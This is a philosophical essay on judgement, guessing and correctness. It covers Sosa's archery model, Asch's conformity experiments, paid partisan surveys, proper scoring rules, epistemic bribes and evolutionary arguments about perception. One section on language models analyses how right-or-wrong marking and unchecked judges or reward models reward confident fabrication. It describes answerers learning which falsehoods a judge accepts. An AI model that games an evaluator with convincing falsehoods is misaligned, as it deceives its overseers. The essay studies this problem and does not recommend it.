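The quiz contestant is the hardest of the four to classify, because she is at least trying to say something true. Sosa denies that she judges. He starts from affirming, which means saying something aloud or silently to oneself, and he calls an affirmation alethic when the person makes it in order to affirm truly.

The athlete's "you can do it" is not alethic, but the contestant's "yes" is, since only a true answer wins. Sosa therefore requires more than alethic affirmation for judgement. As Ball explains, he compares judging with archery. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because it is skilful. On Sosa's account, to judge is to affirm something in an attempt to get it right aptly. The contestant doesn't care whether skill or luck gets her the right answer, so she is guessing.

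One of Sosa's own examples, which appears in Carter's *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, complicates this. A patient reads down an optician's chart until the letters are so small that he can't be sure whether he is looking at an E or an F. He keeps going because the test requires an answer and, without knowing it, gets that line right every year. Sosa says that the patient is guessing, but also that he has a low grade of knowledge, because his eyesight reliably produces the right answers. He lacks well-founded assurance that his eyesight is good enough for letters of that size. Confidence alone wouldn't be enough, since therapy could make him more confident without his learning anything about his eyes.

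Carter doubts that the patient knows anything about the small letters. He compares two other characters of Sosa's. One is a basketball player who shoots from just inside the range where he is reliable, with no idea where that range ends. The other is a huntress who has drunk a lot of wine, thinks she will probably miss a rabbit in the fog, and hits it through skill. The player has no view about his reliability, whereas the huntress doubts hers. Carter argues that even reliable guessing involves something like the huntress's doubt, and that this is enough to rule out knowledge. He may well be right, but neither he nor Sosa doubts that the patient's answers are correct. They are correct because the letter on the chart was an F and he said "F".

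Peacocke (2024), in *A simpler model of judgment*, argues against the idea that aiming at aptness separates judging from guessing. An expert who makes an educated guess relies on her skill, and Sosa concedes that she aims at some degree of aptness, though less than ordinary knowledge requires. If guessers can have this aim, it doesn't distinguish judging from guessing. Sosa also says that guessers lack confidence in their answer or in their way of reaching it. Peacocke replies that confidence is separate from aim, because a person can be sure that her method is good while aiming only at the right answer.

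Peacocke also thinks that Sosa asks too much of ordinary people. Nobody can intend to do something aptly without the concept of aptness, but that is a philosopher's concept, and people judge that it is raining without having it. On her simpler model, to judge is just to affirm something in an attempt to answer a question correctly. This model may count some guesses as judgements, since the contestant is also trying to answer correctly. But she argues that Sosa's model may count them too, so ruling out guesses is no reason to prefer his.

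McGrath goes further and denies that judging is an act done with an aim. Suppose you learn that a candidate is far ahead in the polls and judge that she will win. You seem to judge this directly on the basis of the polls. But if judging were affirming in order to affirm truly, it would be like going to Blueprint in order to visit the best café. Before affirming that she will win, you would have to believe, on the basis of the polls, that she will or probably will. If you already believe that she will win, the judgement can't be how you came to believe it. If you believe only that she probably will, you have to leap from "probably true" to "true", when you could have relied on the polls directly.

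Sosa could avoid this by denying that people form beliefs by judging. McGrath considers this reply but thinks it gives up too much, because people looking into a question want to reach a judgement precisely in order to make up their minds. On his argument, silent affirmation seems to belong with speech rather than with judgement, so the contestant who says "yes" under her breath before she presses the buzzer has only made her guess quietly.

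Modelling judgement on archery faces a more general difficulty. In his review of Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Ram Neta observes that mechanisms also perform, and that their performances can be accurate, adroit and apt. A heart, for example, can pump blood well or badly. Sosa says that judging differs because the judge chooses to do it. Neta asks what this adds, and finds no answer in the book beyond related words such as "free" or "responsible".

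Some philosophers think the gap between guessing and believing is much smaller than Sosa supposes. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, imagine a student, Latif, who has places at four law schools. Going by past applicants, the chance that he will choose Yale is 38%, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a natural guess, though it is probably false. "Not Yale" has a probability of 62% and is a peculiar guess. "Yale or Harvard" (68%) sounds fine, whereas "Yale, Stanford or NYU" (70%) sounds odd, because it leaves out Harvard, which is more likely than Stanford or NYU.

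Dorst and Mandelkern explain the pattern by a trade-off. A guesser wants an answer that is both likely to be true and informative, but more specific answers are usually less likely to be true. They also support Ben Holguín's proposal that people's beliefs are their best guesses. This fits the relaxed way people say "I think he'll go to Yale", but it fits less well with the radiologist who won't call a patch malignant at 38%, even when cancer is the most likely single explanation of what she sees.

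Whichever view of belief is right, the example shows that a good guess is different from a correct one. On these figures, "Yale" is a good guess even if Latif goes to Harvard, and "NYU" is a poor guess even if he goes there.

### When jumping is right and there is probably no snake

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, makes the same separation. It treats a choice as the product of a person's credences in the various possibilities and how good or bad each outcome would be for her. Her credences come from the evidence, while the value of each outcome depends on what she cares about and affects only what she should do.

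Suppose that the evidence of the woman in the grass supports a credence of 0.05 that the shape is a snake. She loses 1 unit if she jumps needlessly, through embarrassment and the occasional twisted ankle. She loses 100 if she stays beside a real snake, and nothing if she jumps away from one. Her average loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if she jumps and 0.05 × 100 = 5 if she stays. She ought to jump, although she would also be judging well if she said "that's probably not a snake". She ought to jump at any credence above 1/101, or just under 0.01.

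An onlooker who sees her jump therefore learns very little about what she thinks. She might be nearly certain that there is a snake or nearly certain that there isn't. He can learn more by watching her when the stakes change. Suppose she puts on thick boots, which reduce the harm from a missed snake to only 5.

| Her credence in a snake | Legs | Average cost of jumping | Average cost of staying | Better choice |
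|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | bare | 0.95 | 5 | jump |
| 0.5 | bare | 0.5 | 50 | jump |
| 0.05 | in boots | 0.95 | 0.25 | stay |
| 0.5 | in boots | 0.5 | 2.5 | jump |

The cautious woman and the alarmist both jump when their legs are bare. When they wear boots, the alarmist still jumps but the cautious woman stays where she is.

This method works only if the onlooker knows what the outcomes are worth to her. A bare-legged person with a credence of 0.5 who rated the harm of a bite at about 5.3 would find staying worse than jumping by the same factor as one with a credence of 0.05 who rated it at 100. Frank Ramsey, who proposed in the 1920s to measure people's credences by the bets they would take, knew that he had to measure their values at the same time. Some of his successors concluded that a credence is just a pattern in a person's choices. On their view, no separate judgement lies behind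 her jump, though any one jump still differs from the pattern it belongs to.

Evolutionary psychologists have had to face this difficulty. In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle defend error management theory, which Haselton had earlier developed with David Buss. Engineers set smoke alarms to go off too easily because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm. Haselton and Nettle argue that natural selection has set many human capacities in the same way. Where one kind of error was regularly more harmful than the other over evolutionary time, they expect people to lean towards the less harmful kind. They argue that beliefs can be biased in this way too. For example, listeners judge an approaching sound to be closer than a receding sound at the same distance, which would have given our ancestors extra time to get out of the way.

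If they are right, selection, which is a sort of feedback, has rewarded false judgements. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson replied in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010) that the argument from costs doesn't show this. When the costs are unequal, a creature that has accurate credences and weighs the costs properly will also behave as if danger were likely, as the woman with bare legs does. Counting jumps therefore doesn't show that a creature's beliefs are biased, because that requires showing that its credences are higher than its evidence supports. The experiments on approaching sounds are better evidence, because the listeners were estimating distances and didn't have to dodge anything.

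This reply assumes a creature that can keep probabilities separate from how bad each error would be, and combine the two afresh each time. Dominic Johnson and colleagues pointed out in *The Evolution of Error* (2013) that real brains may not be able to do this, or may not have time. A simple mechanism that exaggerates danger could then be the best that selection could produce, and the bias in belief would be real.

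A simple enough animal, though, may not have a belief that could be biased. Suppose a single state in a lizard both registers the shape and triggers the jump. Ruth Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations because they describe the situation and direct behaviour at once. The state is nearly always wrong if it means "snake", but nearly always right if it means "enough of a chance of a snake to be worth jumping". The lizard's behaviour fits either reading, and there may be no separate judgement that could make the jump correct.

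### Whether assertion comes before judgement

So far, the judgement has come first and the response has expressed it. Gottlob Frege set out this order in his essay *Thought* (1918). He distinguished three acts: grasping a thought, which one can do while only wondering about it; judging, which is acknowledging that the thought is true; and asserting, which is showing that judgement to others. On this view, someone can make judgements all her life without ever expressing them.

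In *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), Dummett explained judgement through assertion rather than the other way round, taking judgement to be assertion turned inward. Assertion is a public act with conventions that children learn and that anyone can see people keep or break. We can describe those conventions without mentioning anything hidden. It is much harder to say what it would be to acknowledge a truth inwardly with no language to express it.

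Wilfrid Sellars had told a story with a similar moral in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He imagines ancestors who can talk about public things, including one another's remarks, but have no words for thoughts. A genius named Jones notices that people often behave intelligently while saying nothing. He explains this by supposing that something like speech goes on inside them. Jones teaches the others his theory, and in time they learn to report their thoughts without watching their own behaviour.

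Brandom, who builds on Sellars, describes assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994) as taking on a commitment in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. If you say that the tomato is red, you commit yourself to its being coloured, and you owe others a reason if they challenge you. Other speakers keep score of your commitments and whether you are entitled to them. For Brandom, the parrot says nothing because it takes on no commitments, not because it lacks some private inner event.

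If these philosophers are right, a spoken answer doesn't get its correctness from a judgement behind it. Whatever standard applies to judgements comes from the public practice of making and correcting assertions. Dummett and Brandom still judge assertions by whether things are as the speaker says. Neither concludes, as a feedback theorist might hope, that correct judgements are simply those the practice rewards. Dummett compares truth to winning a game, because the point of asserting is to aim at saying what is true, as the point of playing is to aim at winning. Brandom insists that everyone in a community might take a claim to be correct when it isn't.

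Much of the appeal of putting assertion first comes from how people learn. Children learn to call things red, and so to sort them as English speakers do, from other people's corrections. But what comes first in learning need not come first in explanation. Many children learn to add on their fingers, though sums aren't about fingers. Sellars keeps the two orders separate. According to Jones's theory, inner episodes cause outward speech, even though people had words for speech long before they had words for thoughts. So we may get our idea of thinking from talking, even if thinking causes the talking.

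Correction also depends on what the learner already notices and expects. A toddler who calls a cat "dog" can learn from her father's "no" only if she sees some difference between the two animals and expects the word to apply to one of them. Dummett accepted that animals and small children have what he called "proto-thoughts", which they can't separate from what they are doing at the moment. His opponents can then ask why a dog that runs to the cupboard where it saw someone put the biscuits isn't right or wrong about where the biscuits are.

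McGrath's argument also challenges Dummett's view that judgement is assertion performed inwardly. Assertion rests on evidence only through a belief, but judgement seems to rest on it directly, which is odd if Dummett is right. He could answer that performing an act inwardly changes some of its features. For instance, nobody can tell herself an ordinary lie, because there is no audience to deceive.

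Hinchman (2007), in *Judging as Inviting Self-Trust*, keeps part of the idea that judgement is an inward conversation, but doesn't accept that it is simply inner assertion. He thinks that when you judge something, you represent yourself to yourself as having conclusive grounds for it. This is like inviting your own trust, and you come to believe the thing by accepting the invitation. Because a hearer can distrust a speaker, the theory predicts that a person might judge something and fail to believe it.

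Hinchman's example is a hiker who has lost the trail. She has just had wonderful news and is too giddy to take anything seriously. She looks round, judges that the trail is to the right, and feels inclined to set off. Then she reflects that she is in no state to be trusted, and stays where she is. Hinchman says that she has judged that the trail is to the right but doesn't believe it. He also points out that people talk of trusting their own judgement but never of trusting their own belief.

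One might object that the hiker has only a hunch, not a judgement, because she hasn't stopped doubting. Hinchman agrees that this is true of someone who suspects she has weighed the evidence badly. The giddy hiker worries instead that she may have settled the question on too little evidence, given what is at stake. It is hard to say whether that difference is enough for her judgement to stand. If it is, her doubts give her a reason not to walk to the right, but they don't affect whether her judgement was correct, which depends on where the trail is.

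### Asch's lines

Experiments can separate what people say from what they think. Solomon Asch, an American psychologist, ran the best-known ones in the early 1950s. He showed a group of male students a line and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three other lines was the same length. All but one of the group were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject answered last or nearly last. People who did the task without the group made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In the main series, the 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers on those 12 rounds. About a quarter of them never did.

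These figures are counts of answers, and the same wrong answer can come from different judgements. Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards and sorted those who had yielded into groups. A very few seemed to have seen the lines as the majority described them. Most had seen the difference but concluded that their eyes must be at fault, since everyone else agreed. Others had never doubted their eyes but went along because they couldn't bear to stand out.

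A man who concluded that his eyes were at fault gave a false answer that expressed a false judgement. That judgement may have been reasonable, because seven people with normal eyesight are seldom all wrong about a line. A man who just didn't want to stand out gave the same false answer, but his judgement was true. If Asch had paid his subjects for agreeing with the group, both men would have earned the money.

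The subjects had reasons to shade what they told a professor in the interviews, since it is less embarrassing to say "I thought I must be wrong" than "I said what I knew was false". Experiments that changed what the subject stood to lose give better evidence. When Asch let the subject write his answers down while the others called theirs out, errors fell sharply, as one would expect if many subjects had been hiding what they thought. In a related experiment from 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard put people in separate cubicles, where they answered anonymously by pressing buttons. Errors became less frequent but didn't disappear. Some people evidently took the others' answers as information about the lines, and later researchers have tried to find out whether the group can even change what people see.

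### Paying partisans for correct answers

Political surveys raise the same problem on a larger scale. American Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, and each side's errors tend to favor its own party. They may have different beliefs, or they may know the answer, or know that they don't know it, and use the question to show support for their party.

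John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In a 2008 national survey, they told some randomly chosen respondents that each correct answer would improve their chance of winning a $200 gift card. The gap between the parties was about 55% smaller among these respondents than among the rest. In a later online experiment, they paid small sums directly for correct answers, which cut the gap by about 60%. When they also paid a smaller amount for saying "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

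In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported similar experiments with questions about the economy under George W. Bush. Offering a dollar or two for each correct answer roughly halved the partisan difference between answers. They concluded that ordinary surveys record a mixture of what partisans know and what they would like to be true.

The payments for "don't know" suggest that many respondents who had given a loyal answer had no view about what had happened to the deficit and were repeating what people on their side say. An unpaid survey would have recorded them as misinformed.

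Later studies make the gap look less like a performance. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) offered people money for correct answers and let them look things up first. The money narrowed the gap only modestly and did nothing to stop people from choosing sources that leaned their way. Someone who consults a friendly source when a correct answer earns him money presumably trusts it. Adam Berinsky (2018) tried various ways to discourage people from endorsing political rumours they didn't believe, and found little change.

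The amount of cheering seems to vary with the question. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of two inauguration crowds in Washington, without saying which inauguration each showed, and asked which had more people. One crowd was obviously larger. About 15% of Trump's voters picked the smaller crowd, which was from his inauguration, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. It is hard to believe that those Trump voters saw more people in that photograph.

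The payments don't guarantee sincerity either. Money might make people think harder rather than speak more frankly, so that some work out an answer they didn't have before. And the researchers pay for agreement with their answer key. A Republican who is convinced that the government falsifies its unemployment figures can still earn his dollar by giving the official number. This difficulty would remain if the researchers asked for credences and paid by a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by stating their real degree of belief. They would still have to score the responses against the key, so a man who distrusts the key would do best to state how likely he thinks it is that the key lists "unemployment fell" as the correct answer.

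## When feedback rewards the truth and when it does not

A survey that pays people for stating their real degree of belief must score them so that they expect to earn the most by being honest. Suppose a hospital has error-free biopsy results on file, and the trainee radiologist knows they are error-free. The hospital shows her an old mammogram and asks how likely the patch is to be a tumour. It can score her answer against the biopsy result in a way that makes her expect to do best by stating exactly what she thinks.

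### Paying for honest credences

The best-known method comes from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for assessing weather forecasts. If she states a probability r that there is a tumour, her penalty is (1 − r)² if there is one and r² if there isn't. Stating 0.7 gives her a penalty of 0.09 if there is a tumour and 0.49 if there isn't.

Now suppose her real credence is p. She expects the first penalty with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so her expected penalty is

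p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

This expands to p − 2pr + r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term depends only on how uncertain she is, so her statement cannot change it. The first term is a square, so it reaches its minimum of zero only when r = p. She therefore expects the lowest penalty if she states her real credence. With a credence of 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she states 0.7, 0.25 if she states 0.5 and 0.30 if she states 1. A scoring rule is proper if stating your real credence gives the best expected score, whatever that credence is.

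A simpler rule would award r points if there is a tumour and 1 − r if there isn't. This linear rule also gives more points for numbers closer to the truth, but it rewards her for exaggerating. If her credence is 0.7, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for stating 0.7 and 0.7 points for stating 1. She does best to state 1 whenever her credence is above 0.5 and 0 whenever it is below. The hospital's files would then record certainty even in cases where nobody in the department was certain.

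The Brier penalty also gives her a reason to improve her credences. Suppose only 40% of the patches she honestly gives 0.7 are tumours. Her average penalty on them is (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.33. The penalty would fall to 0.24 if she learned to give them 0.4 instead, and it could fall to zero if she learned to tell the tumours from the rest.

A proper rule gives her a reason to be honest only if she wants a low expected penalty. Suppose the hospital instead gives a prize to whichever of two trainees has the lower penalty on a single scan. Both have a credence of 0.7, and the other trainee states 0.7. If she also states 0.7, she only ties. If she states 0.8, she wins whenever there is a tumour, which she thinks is 70% likely. The penalty is still proper, but the prize gives her a reason to exaggerate.

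Both the Brier penalty and the linear score compare what she states with whether there is a tumour, so the hospital has to know the answer before it can use either. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards people for matching the facts, and it can't replace the facts as a standard.

In epistemic utility theory, some philosophers use penalties like Brier's to measure how accurate a credence is. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, reports Patrick Maher and Allan Gibbard's objection that the value this theory assigns to credences goes far beyond accuracy. One might agree because the linear rule also ranks a credence of 0.7 in a truth above a credence of 0.6, so the idea that closer to the truth is better can't by itself justify choosing Brier's rule over the linear one.

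Horowitz proposes to measure accuracy by guesses instead. A person who has to choose between two statements, and wants only to choose a true one, should choose the one in which she has more credence. Her credences are accurate to the extent that they lead her to true guesses, counting only choices between a truth and a falsehood. This measure can distinguish a credence of 0.7 from one of 0.6. Suppose the trainee has to choose between "there is a tumour" and "this spinner will stop in the red", when red covers 65% of the dial. With a credence of 0.7 in the tumour she picks the tumour, and with 0.6 she picks the spinner. If there is a tumour and the spinner stops outside the red, only the higher credence leads to a true guess.

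### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Horowitz's guessers have to choose an answer, but most examinations let people leave a question blank. Many give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that under such marking the best response is never "I don't know", whatever the person believes. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, more than a blank does.

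OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* suggests that feedback rewarding guesses helps to explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore one that is otherwise just as good but says when it doesn't know. According to the paper, the tests don't directly cause the falsehoods, but they do encourage guessing.

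The repair is to take points off for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a level of confidence t, announcing it in the instructions, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Someone whose probability of being right is p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so she should answer when she is more confident than t and otherwise say "I don't know". If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Someone who is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, and should leave the question blank. At 80% she expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

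Some large examinations have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues think it is essential to announce the threshold. If the test-taker doesn't know the penalty, she can't tell whether 60% confidence is enough to justify answering, and her score will partly depend on how well she guesses what the examiner wants.

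The examiner still learns little about her confidence from an answer marked this way, since at t = 0.75 she should answer whether her confidence is 0.76 or 0.99. But the examiner can ask again with a different threshold, just as an onlooker learns more about whether someone expects a snake by watching them both in boots and with bare legs. If she answers at 0.75 and declines at 0.9, her confidence is probably between the two.

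If the examiner uses every threshold, the result is Brier's rule. Suppose he picks t at random between 0 and 1, awards 1 − t points for a right answer and takes off t for a wrong one, which keeps the same ratio of penalty to reward. Someone who answers whenever t is below r scores, on average over the thresholds, r − r²/2 if her answer is right and −r²/2 if it is wrong. The first equals ½ − (1 − r)²/2. So her score is minus half the Brier penalty, plus half a point for being right that doesn't depend on r.

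Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models to give both an answer and a confidence in it, and reward them with one point for a right answer minus a Brier penalty on the confidence. The point is necessary because the Brier penalty alone can reward deliberate errors. Under that penalty alone, a test-taker whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.24 if she stated 60% confidence. She could avoid any penalty by giving an answer she knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the extra point, she expects 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 from her best answer and 0 from the deliberate error. In general, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p² if she states her confidence honestly, so she does best by giving the most likely answer and her true confidence in it.

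### The judge who cannot check

All of these scores depend on someone knowing the right answer. Often the person giving the reward knows less about the question than the person answering it, and has to judge the answer by how convincing it is.

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of false answers that are fluent, confident and close to what he expected, but only 60% of true answers that he finds surprising or hard to follow. If each acceptance earns one point, these false answers earn 0.7 points on average and the true ones earn 0.6. Someone who knows a surprising truth would therefore score higher on average by giving a false answer that sounds right.

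This judge may be fairly reliable overall. Suppose he also accepts 95% of familiar truths, and that out of 1,000 answers he sees 800 familiar truths, 100 unfamiliar truths and 100 polished falsehoods. He judges 760 + 60 + 30 = 850 of them correctly, or 85%. An employer who checked this record might reasonably let him give out the rewards. But the people he rewards can choose what to show him. Once they notice what he accepts, they will show him more polished falsehoods, and his record will get worse.

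The repair for right-or-wrong marking makes this problem worse. If the judge takes off three points for every answer he rejects, a polished falsehood earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, and an unfamiliar truth earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Saying "I don't know" is now the best choice, and the average loss for telling the truth is three times the loss for the falsehood. A majority vote among three judges like him doesn't help either. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority accepts about 78% of polished falsehoods and 65% of unfamiliar truths, so the falsehoods' lead grows from 10 percentage points to nearly 14.

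A judge's rewards favour the truth on a question only if he accepts the true answer more readily than the most convincing false one anyone can give. Comparing average falsehoods with average truths would be misleading, because a judge who rejects nine falsehoods in ten might still reward lying if people could learn which falsehoods he accepts.

A judge like this may be a program. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training, push the language model towards detailed fabrications if they score confident, wordy answers above accurate ones. Kalai and colleagues mention that several of the tests they examined use a language model to mark answers, so a wrong answer may sometimes pass as right.

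A defender of the feedback standard can rightly reply that this is just bad feedback and that a better judge would catch the falsehoods, but "better" here means better at telling which answers are true. If approval made answers correct, we could not say that this judge had approved the wrong ones.

### Trading one false belief for ten true ones

A bribe for believing a falsehood is usually money or comfort, which have nothing to do with truth. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a bribe that someone who cares only about accuracy might want to take. Emily is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. She knows that ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. She also knows that if her credence that there is a child in front of her is 0, all ten will certainly come out to play, and that if it is 1, each will come out only if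 a fair die lands on an even number.

| Emily's credence in the child she sees | Penalty for that credence | Her credence that each of the ten will come out | Penalty for those ten credences | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 2.5 |

Emily makes her credences more accurate in total by denying what is in front of her eyes. With only four children in the summerhouse, her total penalty would be the same whether or not she denied it, and with five or more, denying it gives her the lower penalty.

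This result is consistent with the Brier penalty being proper. In the proof that honesty is best, the tumour was fixed and only the trainee's statement changed. In the garden, the facts change with Emily's credence, so giving up a true belief makes ten other questions easy for her.

Emily's denial is false, because there is a child in front of her, and nobody thinks it is correct. Greaves's case challenges epistemic consequentialism, a theory of rationality on which a person should have whatever credences best promote accuracy. The theory seems to recommend the denial, which most people think would be irrational.

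Selim Berker objects to such trade-offs in general. In one example, an atheist scientist can get a grant only by sincerely believing in God, and would use the money for research that gave him many true beliefs. Those later truths don't make it reasonable for him to believe in God now. As Horowitz summarises the objection, epistemic utility theory treats belief as a gamble in which gains on one bet can make up for losses on another. Berker compares this with the familiar complaint that utilitarianism would sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. Accurate beliefs about a summerhouse can't justify a false belief about the child on the grass, because evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

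Some consequentialists reply that the table leaves out most of Emily's falsehoods. Suppose she takes the bribe and all ten children come out. If she denies that there is a child in front of her, she must also deny the true statement that there is a child in front of her and the first summerhouse child is playing. There is one such combined statement for each of the ten summerhouse children, and each adds 1 to her penalty, for a total of 11. If she refuses the bribe, she has a credence of 0.5 in each combined statement, and her total is 2.5 + 10 × 0.25 = 5. If we count every statement that can be built from the eleven simple ones, her average penalty is 0.5 if she takes the bribe and just under 0.25 if she doesn't.

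This is ingenious, but it depends on counting all those statements equally. Emily may care about which children are playing but not about the combinations. If so, the bribe may still look good to her, and the consequentialist has no obvious reason to tell her she cares about the wrong things.

Others reply that consequentialists should assess a credence by how well it fits the world rather than by its effects. Emily can see the child, so a credence of 1 fits every way things might now be, and a credence of 0 fits none. This gives the right answer for the right reason, but it gives up much of what was distinctive about consequentialism, since a belief's effects no longer count in its favour, even when they are gains in accuracy.

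Consequentialists can also accept the trade. If Emily cared only about the total accuracy of her beliefs, she would have a good reason to take a pill that made her believe there was no child, though that belief would still be false, as with the flat-earth pill. The blog post *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* notes that Greaves assumes Emily could maximise her expected accuracy by taking the bribe. Without a pill, however, it is doubtful that she could make herself believe there was no child.

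### Fitness and truth

Natural selection rewards behaviour that leaves more descendants. Error management theorists expect it to have biased some human beliefs. The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further, arguing that it would drive accurate perception to extinction.

His argument starts from resources that are best in middling amounts. An animal can die of thirst with too little water and drown in too much. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues illustrate this in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. Suppose the frog can have only four sensations. They might divide pools by saltiness, from very fresh to very salty, or by how good the pools are for eggs, in which case very fresh and very salty water would feel the same. A frog with the second set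 can't tell which of two pools is saltier, but it will lay its eggs in better places.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez calculates how well an animal does when choosing among three bananas. Bananas range in colour from green through yellow to black, and their food value is highest in the middle of that range. The animal has four signals and takes the banana with the highest-ranking one. If a perfect banana is worth 1, the animal averages 0.48 with the best signals that keep the colours in order and 0.67 with signals matched to food value. If bananas simply became more nutritious as they became yellower, keeping the colours in order would be best.

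*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, turns the idea into a theorem about two strategies. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world for each sensation, then chooses the sensation whose most probable state would benefit it most. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy chooses the sensation with the highest average benefit across all the states that might have caused it.

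Their example has three foods and two sensations, which we can think of as smells A and B.

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Second | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Third | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Smell A most likely comes from the second food, worth 4, and smell B from the third, worth 3. The Truth animal therefore chooses A. But B is more likely than A to come from the rare first food, worth 20. The average benefit is 5 for A and 6.6 for B, so the Fitness-only animal chooses B and eventually replaces the Truth animal.

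In their theorem, Prakash and colleagues put the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth at at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible sensations, across all possible benefits and prior probabilities. This bound is 1/3 for four sensations and about 0.98 for a hundred. They reach it by counting the ways the two strategies could favour the same option, as if every pairing were equally likely. This assumption is questionable because both strategies use the same probabilities and benefits, which should make them agree more often than chance. If each sensation had only one possible cause, they would always agree.

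A bigger problem is the theorem's notion of truth, under which the Truth animal ignores every possibility except the most probable one. A woman who acted like that would stand still in long grass whenever a snake was less likely than not. An animal that had accurate credences about all three foods and wanted a good meal would choose B. On this reading, the example shows that it is unwise to act on one's best guess alone. It doesn't show that accurate credences are a handicap, and the Fitness-only calculation uses them.

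Hoffman's side can answer that an animal needn't do the calculation, because selection could simply give it a liking for smell B. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) asks whether the theorem describes cases where the fitness-first animal needs the truth to work out its payoffs or cases where a shortcut will do. The abstract of the published *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* also says the result depends on assuming that perception involves inferring states of the objective world, an assumption Hoffman and his colleagues reject. They think perception is more like a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but don't resemble anything inside the machine.

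A shortcut is most likely to be enough when the animal has one task. Prakash and colleagues assume that the animal perceives in a fixed way and knows a fixed relation between states of the world and benefits. They argue that the theorem still holds if that relation changes, because the same benefits apply to both strategies at any moment. But a preference for smell B helps the animal only while choosing smell B brings a benefit.

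Martínez's main example is based on bark beetles, which choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In his model, a faint smell is best on dark bark and a strong smell is best on light bark, and the two colours are equally common. The beetle's sense of smell has four signals and no access to the colour. Another part of the beetle combines the signal with the colour. Signals that track the benefits for one bark colour earn about 0.40, because they fail on the other. Signals that mark a smell as good if it would suit either colour earn 0.44. Signals that only rank smells by strength earn 0.66, because the beetle can then look for a weak smell on dark bark and a strong one on light bark. Ranking earns the most as long as the best smells for the two colours are far enough apart.

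Berke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulated evolution. The more independent goals a fixed way of perceiving had to serve, the more accurate the most successful ones became. Their frog also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, so it would hunt poorly if fresh water and very salty water felt the same to it. A person may want a stick for a fire and then as a weapon, and the stick doesn't look different when her purpose changes. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argue that changes in the environment also favour perception that is at least partly accurate.

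These replies undermine the general claim that rewarding success eliminates accurate perception, because that claim depends on the animal using each perception for only one purpose. They don't establish that people perceive the world as it is. Martínez's beetle gets the order of some smells right, and Hoffman could accept this modest sort of truth while still denying that space and physical objects are real.

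Even a frog that sensed only how good each pool was for its eggs could be mistaken. If a pool felt good but its water then killed the eggs, the frog would have misperceived the pool. Martínez notes that even if we doubt that animals track objective facts, they could still track facts about what is useful to them.

### When the two standards agree

A hospital that wanted its feedback to agree with the match standard on every judgement would have to arrange several things.

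- The feedback has to depend on the tissue, through a biopsy or some other check that the trainee can't influence. A supervisor's opinion will do only if he accepts each true report more readily than the most convincing false one.
- She must be able to express doubt, and the score must be proper, so that she gains nothing by exaggerating or by guessing when she should say "I don't know".
- Her judgement must not change the fact she is judging. This condition fails in Emily's garden, and also for a waiter who expects a poor tip, serves the table badly and gets one.
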